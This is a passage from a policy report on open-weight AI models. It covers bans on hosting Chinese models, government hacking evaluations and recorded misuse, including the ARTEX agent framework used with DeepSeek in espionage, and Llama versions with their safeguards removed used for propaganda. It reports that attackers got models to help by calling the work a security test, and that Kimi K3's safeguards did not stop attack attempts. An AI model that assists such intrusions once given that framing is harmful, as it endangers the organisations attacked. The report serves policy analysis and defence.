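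A ban would have a legal basis. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology from foreign adversaries that poses an undue security risk. It used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 against a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. Just Security suggests that the department could use either approach to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, but recommends public testing first.

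Sanctions on Moonshot might achieve part of what a ban would. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If sanctions made such an agreement illegal, large American cloud companies could not lawfully offer K3. Sanctions would not stop criminals from running the model on rented servers, because they would not seek an agreement anyway.

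Derived models would be the hardest to cover. Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5. Officials could write a rule against fine-tuned versions of Chinese weights, since a fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's architecture. A model like CTGT's would be harder to cover, because it learned from a Chinese model's answers and need not contain any of that model's weights. A rule covering every model trained on Chinese models' outputs might include many American ones. The Chinese ministry claims that American companies often train on Chinese models, but officials would have to establish which ones do.

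### Copies already held and future releases

Some governments have helped pay for models that depend on Chinese weights. The Japanese company Rakuten, which received money from a government programme, launched its AI 3.0 model in March 2026, and outsiders discovered from its configuration files that it was based on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Abeja, another Japanese company funded by the programme, built a model on Qwen, and that Singapore also used Qwen for Sea-Lion, its flagship national model.

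China cannot switch these models off. Rakuten has its own copy of the weights and can run and alter it whatever the Chinese government decides. The draft export rules also do not restrict published technology. But China can affect the supply of newer models, and Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes the resulting uncertainty for Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

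ChinaTalk points out that most recent additions to China's export catalogue concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where the rest of the world depends on Chinese production. Model weights give China less leverage. A carmaker that can't buy magnets has to stop production when its stock runs out, but a company that can't get the next Qwen can keep using the old one, which works as well as before, though it gradually falls behind rival models. Rakuten launched its model about 15 months after the first version of DeepSeek V3 appeared, so weights more than a year old can still be useful.

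A foreign user can also switch suppliers. Sea-Lion's developers had used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before they turned to Qwen. They would lose time and perhaps some quality by switching back, and the loss would grow if Chinese models pulled further ahead of other open-weight models. China's influence over foreign users therefore depends on its staying ahead and continuing to publish models. If it withheld them to punish one country, others would have a reason to look for alternatives.

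A model that has already been downloaded can still carry its developer's influence. A national model built on Chinese weights may inherit Chinese positions on Taiwan unless someone tests for them and trains them out. Just Security also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. That could be an accidental effect of the censorship training. American officials also worry about deliberate backdoors, though Albergotti notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. The Japanese and Singaporean developers can at least inspect and retrain their copies.

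### Better containment, for some purposes

China can limit what most of its people encounter better than an open society can. Its government decides which chatbots the public may use and has made the largest foreign download site inconvenient to reach, and Chinese companies remove what officials tell them to. This may be enough for political censorship. A government that wants most people not to discuss Tiananmen can tolerate a few thousand engineers with uncensored models on their laptops, as long as the engineers don't share the answers.

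China's control over chatbots and foreign websites is much less useful against crime. A fraudster needs neither, because he can download a Qwen model from a domestic site and alter it on his own machine, where the filing rules do not apply. Chinese police have wider powers to search private machines than American police do, but they first need a reason to suspect him. The exposure argument overstates the difference between the two countries on private machines, where it locates most of the danger.

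China could go further by requiring a licence to possess weights, or by making computer manufacturers scan for unapproved models. These rules would first affect the programmers, students and start-ups that its AI industry relies on. Under the existing controls, companies already have to file their services, train them to give approved answers and find ways around a firewall to follow research abroad. They also lose sales because of the censorship. CTGT's chief executive told Albergotti that banks hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases, partly because inherited censorship might distort an assessment of, say, the Chinese property market.

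In an open society such as the United States, similar controls would deprive start-ups of cheap models, and voters and courts would probably not accept routine searches of private computers. But an American ban on hosting Chinese models would leave the country in roughly China's position, where large companies would comply and people with their own hardware could keep running the models. China might be able to achieve tighter control, but only by policing the engineers who produce its models.

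## What released models can do and what harm has been recorded

The harm people can do with an altered open-weight model depends on how capable the model is. Governments have measured capability mainly in hacking, which is easier to test than fraud or propaganda because an attack on a practice network either works or fails, and nobody gets hurt.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. AISI gave them two kinds of test, found the hosted models with the most similar results, and measured the capability lag from those models' release.

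The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill. A technical person who knows little about security could do 18 of them, while eight would usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

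In the second test, the models had to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish without help. One network, "The Last Ones", imitates that of a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

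AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network, which must be more than seven months. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

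The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, an attack on the simulated network that used 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' abilities because it made no special effort to improve their performance. But the simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run bank.

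### The American evaluations

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, estimates a model's general ability from many tests at once. Its method comes from school exams, where a student who answers hard questions correctly deserves more credit than one who answers the same number of easy ones. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

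P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability.

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

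GLM-5.2 was closer to the hosted models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. AISI found the same match in hacking ability on its short tasks.

| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Hosted model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | DeepSeek, tests of its own choice | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
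| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| **GLM-5.2** | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| **GLM-5.2** | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| **GLM-5.2** | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
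| **GLM-5.2** | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

### Why the lag depends on the test

Estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from about two months to about eight, partly because different organizations chose the tests. DeepSeek chose the tests for its own report, while CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results and included some with unpublished questions. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

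Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. And when a test is so easy that several generations of models score close to 100%, a new open-weight model looks as capable as the newest hosted one, although a harder test would show a difference.

Open-weight models also tend to do better at answering questions than at long practical tasks. In CAISI's tests in late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Anthropic's older Opus 4 by five points on graduate-level science, but trailed it by about ten points on repairing software and by sixteen on one of the two hacking tests.

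Even a reliable lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability, because hosted models improve unevenly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the best models of February, but those were already far behind the best models of June.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. The British and American institutes tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, and the simulated network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The results appear in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and, for the American average on ExploitBench, in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US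 models by a wide margin*:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench score** | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| **Tasks with the most severe outcome** | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| **Average step reached on the network** | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable hosted models did so in six or seven. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

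The institutes had switched off the filters around the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a filtered American model.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is relatively weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. This explanation is possible, but Moonshot's use of the answers is still an American accusation. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 lags less in hacking than in general ability, so the theory doesn't explain Chinese open-weight models as a group.

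The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines for its report *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. But it solved nothing in a harder suite that tests whether models can find new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 has enough security knowledge and that its main weakness is that it isn't reliable enough to finish long operations.

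### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. When CAISI asked sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows how readily the models answer but not whether they can help.

A model's willingness to help matters less when its weights are open, because users can remove the refusals. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous remains better evidence of what an open-weight model can do in biology, though stronger models have since come out. No public report links an open-weight model to a biological attack. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do harm, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg.

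### Recorded misuse

Test results don't show who uses these models to do harm, or against whom. The following cases are the clearest on record, although in some of them the model is unknown:

| Attacker or user | Software | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group** | ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek | More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries |
| **Storm-0940, a China-aligned group** | ARTEX | Customers of an American backup service |
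| **Probably one person in China** | ARTEX | South Korean financial institutions |
| **An unidentified Chinese-speaking operator** | CyberStrikeAI | Schools or universities in Africa and Latin America |
| **CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network** | Altered versions of Llama 3 | Readers in the United States, France and other countries |
| **Chinese military researchers** | A version of Llama | None recorded |

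ARTEX is a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an attack among several AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. A Chinese security engineer put it online in summer 2026, saying it was for authorised testing. He withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of them may belong to legitimate testers. Both criminals and states use the program, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

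The largest documented case involves Vapor Panda. The security company CrowdStrike traced 11 days of attacks in October 2026 to a single ARTEX controller. An operator gave instructions in Chinese, and AI agents chose and ran the commands. The controller mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify (Help Net Security, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026).

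Estimates of how many attacks succeeded vary. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, but this number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The rise in speed is clearer. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

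The South Korean attacks exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's listing, *Counter Adversary Operations*, attributes them to an "unknown threat actor", but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the company thinks they were probably the work of an individual in China. If so, China's real-name rules and its powers over the internet did not stop one person from attacking banks abroad. Storm-0940 gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts by compromising the backup service.

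### Would a hosted model have served the hackers?

ARTEX also works with Claude and with OpenAI's GPT models. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's lower-priced Flash models, because they were cheap, were capable enough and would assist when the attacker described the work as a security test. The best open-weight model's lag in capability may therefore matter less for this kind of crime than governments' tests imply.

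It is also unclear whether the attackers needed the weights. They could have run DeepSeek on their own machines or paid DeepSeek or another company to run it for them, and CrowdStrike's published findings do not establish which. Ding and Anderson write that open-weight models attract hackers because they can run them locally and change their settings, which is a good reason to want the weights but isn't evidence of what Vapor Panda did. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, it misused a hosted service whose model happened to have open weights.

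In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates in AISI's network tests, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Opus. An espionage agency could easily pay $1,200 for access to a foreign ministry, but a small-time criminal attacking hundreds of companies might not be able to pay that much for each one.

Criminals can avoid paying for hosted models by stealing access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found one group of ARTEX users had stolen the keys that customers use to reach AI services, then used those keys to pay for finding more. CrowdStrike (2026) describes another campaign, which abused companies' own language models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Anthropic does not sell Claude to Chinese users, but TechRadar's *The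 great AI Irony* reports that they can buy access from resellers for as little as a tenth of the official price.

Attackers have also used a hosted model for this work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the operation. Anthropic detected the activity itself, closed the accounts and warned the victims. In the Vapor Panda case, a security company found the attackers' infrastructure and gave the warning, and there is no public record of DeepSeek blocking anyone's access.

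Most of these hackers could probably have used a hosted model instead, though it would have cost more and they would have been more likely to lose access. The release of ARTEX may have mattered more than that of any particular model. Capable open-weight models had been available for months, but the attacks began only after ARTEX appeared. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended.

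### Propaganda

The best evidence of propaganda from an altered open-weight model concerns CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. In September 2025 Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, reported that CopyCop was using its own servers to run versions of Llama 3 with their safeguards removed. The network had added more than 200 websites that year, many of them posing as local news outlets in the United States, France and Canada.

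A hosted model could also have written the articles. In 2024, Insikt Group had found signs that CopyCop was using OpenAI's models. By moving to Llama, the network accepted somewhat lower quality to get a model that no American company could monitor or take away. This was an advantage because OpenAI has regularly closed accounts involved in propaganda. The number of websites doesn't show how many people read or believed them.

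Other reports of AI propaganda do not help in assessing open-weight models. CrowdStrike (2025) describes a Russia-linked group that used AI to spread pro-Russian stories and an Iran-linked group that used it to write deceptive emails to American and European targets. The report does not name the models, so these cases could equally involve misuse of hosted ones.

### Military use of Llama

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. This is the best-known case cited to support the allegation that Chinese military users ignored Meta's licence.

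Open weights made an American model available for Chinese military work. A hosted model would have required the army to send its secrets to an American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. But the paper described an experiment, and there was no evidence that the army had used ChatBIT. Meta replied that one outdated American model hardly mattered to a country investing so heavily in its own AI. Meta had an interest in saying so, but its argument has looked more convincing since DeepSeek and Alibaba overtook Llama. The Chinese army would gain little from an American open-weight model today because it can use better Chinese ones.

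### Where the victims are

Most victims whose countries are publicly known are in open societies. Vapor Panda's campaign hit telecommunications companies in the United States and Belgium and a government body in Greece. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* cites CrowdStrike's count of 19 American targets in fields such as defence, semiconductors and medicine. The bank attacks took place in South Korea, which is also an open society.

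Those 19 organisations are fewer than a tenth of Vapor Panda's targets, and the full list is more mixed. The group also broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East, where few governments meet the definition of an open society, and attacked foreign ministries in Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found the attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security doesn't name the model used in that case, so it may not involve open weights, but it shows that attackers with AI agents don't only target rich democracies.

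None of the known victims is in China. The obvious explanation is that most of the known attackers seem to be Chinese or to work for China, and spies look for secrets abroad. Vapor Panda would presumably have attacked the same ministries if their governments had been autocratic. Ordinary criminals may also prefer foreign victims if their own police care less about crimes against foreigners. This gives some support to a weaker form of the exposure argument, in which a closed regime punishes hackers who attack its own people and tolerates those who attack foreigners. Russia was accused of such tolerance long before language models existed, and such a policy would work just as well if the hackers used hosted models.

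Countries with more computers worth attacking should have more victims, whatever their political system. South Korea, for example, has an advanced online banking system and so a great deal to steal. China is also highly digital, so it should have many victims too if the number of targets were the only explanation. A fair comparison would count victims per bank or per connected company, but nobody has published one for attacks with open-weight models.

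China may have had attacks involving released models that outsiders might not know about. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are American companies, and they see most clearly what happens on their own customers' networks. In open societies, victims often have to inform customers or investors, and journalists can investigate those who keep quiet. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, who can keep the reports secret. The Chinese government chooses which attacks to publicise. In October 2025, for example, it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking its national time service.

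Attackers' own records avoid part of this problem. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda's operation, so it could identify targets that had never reported an attack. The 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels could provide a broader sample. If researchers could see whom the panels' operators attacked, they could compare countries without relying on victims to report attacks. The sample would still leave out attackers careful enough to hide their panels.

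Attacks that use open-weight models have harmed open societies, but the record so far doesn't show that openness makes them suffer more than closed regimes. Evidence of many attacks on Chinese companies would count strongly against the argument that openness increases exposure, but outsiders are least likely to get that evidence.

### Defenders use the same models

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. A company investigating a break-in may also prefer to run a model on its own machines, because the evidence can include passwords and customers' data.

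Nobody can yet measure whether these benefits outweigh the harm. The record of misuse is probably more complete than the record of defence, at least in open societies, because a successful attack may produce a public report, while a company that finds and fixes a flaw usually has no reason to announce it.

Some large defenders also have an advantage over attackers who rely on open weights, because they can use stronger hosted models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work and did not release it to the general public. AISI regards the lag as time for such defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough for a bank with a security team. A school like those in Kaspersky's report is unlikely to get early access from Anthropic. It could download an open-weight model for free, but it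 would still need someone who knew how to use it.

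## How much delay one country gains by withholding a model

A developer that keeps a model hosted delays only the people who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to calculate the delay for three groups:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or train a copy on a hosted model's answers.
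- **Defenders** are the many organisations and software maintainers who would use the model to protect systems.
- **Opportunists** would misuse a model that was easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find one.

Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model after a random wait, at a constant yearly rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years. Adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. If the opportunists' rate is close to zero, they wait indefinitely. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured the real ones.

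### What a release adds

At a constant rate, an actor who is still waiting has the same chance of finding a substitute each day, however long the wait has been. At 0.95 a year, the daily chance is 0.95/365, or about 0.26%. The chance of going a whole year without finding one is (1 − 0.0026)^365, or about 39%. As the intervals get shorter than a day, the chance of still having no substitute at time t approaches e^(−λt).

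Let q be the capability that the model gives an actor. The effect of a release follows in three steps:

1. If the developer withholds the model, the actor has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The actor's expected capability is q(1 − e^(−λt)).
2. If the developer releases the model, the actor has capability q for certain.
3. The release therefore adds q − q(1 − e^(−λt)), which equals q·e^(−λt).

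Withholding the model keeps this same amount of capability from the actor at time t. If the model is equally useful to everyone and q is 1, a release adds 0.39 to adversaries' expected capability after one year, 0.50 to defenders' and 1.00 to opportunists'. Withholding therefore holds back opportunists most, but it holds back defenders more than it does the sophisticated adversaries who worry governments most.

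Whether a release helps adversaries or defenders more depends on how fast each is assumed to find substitutes. Commey also works through a case in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. A release then adds 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders.

### Adding a foreign release

The following calculation is this report's extension of Commey's work. Suppose a developer in another country publishes the weights of comparable models at an average rate of two a year. The average wait for one would be six months. This figure is illustrative, although AISI found that open-weight models trailed hosted ones in hacking by a similar margin, four to seven months.

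An actor now has two routes and uses whichever opens first. The chance that neither has opened by time t is e^(−λt) × e^(−2t), or e^(−(λ+2)t), so the two rates simply add:

| | Adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate without the foreign release** | 0.95 | 0.70 | About 0 |
| **Average wait** | 13 months | 17 months | Indefinite |
| **Gain from domestic release after one year** | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
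| **Rate with the foreign release** | 2.95 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| **Average wait** | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| **Gain from domestic release after one year** | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Opportunists wait longest in both cases, but the foreign release changes their position most, because they get the capability after half a year on average instead of never. Withholding still keeps 0.61 of the capability from them after three months, but only 0.14 by the end of the year.

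Commey's rates already include foreign releases, so adding a separate foreign channel may count some of them twice. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because even if the new channel covered every release counted in the 0.95 and 0.70, no group's gain after a year would exceed 0.14.

A foreign release also reaches everyone at once, which violates Commey's assumption that the groups' waiting times are independent. The figures for each group still hold because they depend only on that group's own wait, but the chance that one group gets the capability before another changes. At these rates, there is a 55% chance that the foreign release arrives before either adversaries or defenders find another substitute, in which case neither gets a head start.

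The calculation probably overstates how useful the foreign release is to opportunists, because it assumes that they can use the weights immediately. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, far more than the dozen or so needed just to hold its compressed weights. Some opportunists would have to wait for a smaller version or for a company to host the model cheaply.

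### The same result under either regime

The calculated delay does not depend on either country's political system. If either the United States or China withholds a model and the other publishes a comparable one, a fraudster in the country that withheld it waits six months on average. A closed regime may find it easier to make its developers withhold a model, but it gains no more delay from doing so alone.

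Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so if they stopped, people would have to wait for weaker publishers elsewhere to catch up. China could therefore delay the spread of open-weight capability by more than the United States could by restricting its own open-weight developers. This would change if American companies began to publish their best models.

American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, as Commey points out, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

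Withholding a model does even less against a hostile state that already has a comparable one. It leaves that state's capability unchanged and may take a useful tool away from defenders at home. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that adversaries' access to open-weight models strengthens the case for giving defenders the best hosted ones. A government could still have good reason to withhold the model from opportunists, but it would need to show that this protection outweighed the help defenders lost.

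Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents illustrates that loss. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after hosted models refused to process the real attack commands. Better emergency access to hosted models might also have solved the problem, so the case does not show that defenders always need open weights.

### If both countries withhold, or the foreign model is weaker

If both countries withheld their models, the separate foreign channel would close and the gains from a release would return to 0.39, 0.50 and 1.00. These gains might be larger, because Commey's original rates include some foreign releases. Developers in a third country could undo part of this. If they published comparable models at a rate of 0.5 a year, withholding would still keep 0.61 of the capability from opportunists after one year, instead of 0.14.

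Such an agreement would be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights are easy to copy, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) compares them to encryption software rather than centrifuges. Gomes argues that restricting access alone pushes the problem into places that are harder to see and govern, and proposes international oversight of computing hardware instead.

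China and the United States share an interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two countries could coordinate against such misuse. But China's draft export controls would let most open releases go ahead almost automatically, so even if the United States adopted similar rules, the two countries would not be jointly withholding models.

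Unilateral withholding is more effective when the foreign model is weaker. After a year, an opportunist has an 86% chance of having the foreign model. If that model provides 70% of the withheld model's capability, a domestic release would then add about 0.39 to the opportunist's expected capability, on a scale where the withheld model counts as 1. It would add 0.14 if the two models were equally good. This is again the report's own arithmetic, because Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or not.

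Commey's all-or-nothing approach may be more realistic for some crimes. A model with 70% of the withheld model's capability may write fraudulent emails just as well, in which case withholding the better model does little to prevent fraud. If an attack on a well-defended network requires the full capability, the weaker model may not help at all. A country might therefore gain a long delay for one crime and almost none for another.

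### From capability to harm

A small gain in capability can still lead to great harm, so the figures above aren't enough to decide whether a developer should release a model. Commey weighs the value of the defenders' gain against the harm from the other groups' gains and a separate penalty for irreversible losses. A 0.14 gain for opportunists might be acceptable when the danger is fraud but not when it is a pandemic.

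Commey compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving it first to selected defenders and later to everyone, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Under the main assumptions, the best policy gives defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else, and immediate release with safeguards is a close second. That lead is near the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

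Each policy is best under some assumptions. In 2,048 combinations of assumed values, immediate release with safeguards came first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of values tested, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Hosted access came first in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the range and in 32.3% when the range was wider. The assumed benefits of openness and the risk that hosted access fails affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes.

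The constant rate is also a simplification. Foreign developers may follow a fairly regular schedule, or several may release models soon after one company publishes a new method. If everyone knew that a foreign model would arrive in exactly six months, withholding would deny opportunists the full capability until then and nothing afterwards. Commey also warns that the lag between two releases differs from the time an actor needs to put a model to use.

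### Using the delay

Even a few months may be valuable if defenders use them to prepare. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines it as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread of AI. An open society that took this approach would avoid some of the intrusive enforcement that a lasting ban on weights might require.

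The argument for giving defenders a head start in cybersecurity is that they have more work to do than attackers. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this race as a game. When both sides received successively better models at the same time, attacks became more frequent and defenders ended up hardly better off. When defenders received Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.27 per round.

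In the game, the best head start for Mythos was about 168 days. Some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model. But the ability levels in the game came from GPT-5.1 role-playing a panel of security experts. Attackers in the game also had to use the previous generation of model until the developer released the new one. If comparable foreign models arrived at a rate of 2 a year, there would be a 60% chance that one would arrive within the 168 days.

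### Whether defenders are fast enough

A head start protects people only if defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)),

where μ is the defenders' deployment rate, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that the defenders win the race, and the second is the chance that somebody wins it before the window closes. For a one-year window, the formula gives these results, with the foreign release again added as the report's own extension:

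| Average time to deploy | Without the foreign release | With the foreign release |
|---|---|---|
| **About 5 months** | 70% | 46% |
| **2 years** | 26% | 14% |

A longer window would hardly help the fast defenders, because either they or the adversaries will almost certainly have finished within a year. Patching faster would help them more.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, provides some evidence on how fast defenders work in practice. It began in April 2026, though some participants had already used the model for several weeks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American participants with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company per month. They fixed reported flaws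 as quickly as before.

Compared with large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, though that comparison ended in May, before much of the growth. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Much of that fall is probably due to the larger number of disclosures, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, but Mosk could not see whether users had installed the patches.

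Open-source projects have been much slower. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 that had been patched, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted fixes for only 0.8% of all findings, and only 9.8% had reached a maintainer. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the limited number of people who can check, report and patch flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds the small number of patches suspicious and says Anthropic has not released enough detail for others to judge its data.

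These figures are consistent with Mosk's, because Mosk measured fixing speed only for flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed, while the counts of open-source findings include the backlog. Large companies with security teams can use a head start of several months, but a small open-source project may have barely begun fixing its flaws by the time attackers catch up. Extra money and staff for these projects might therefore achieve more than a longer delay.

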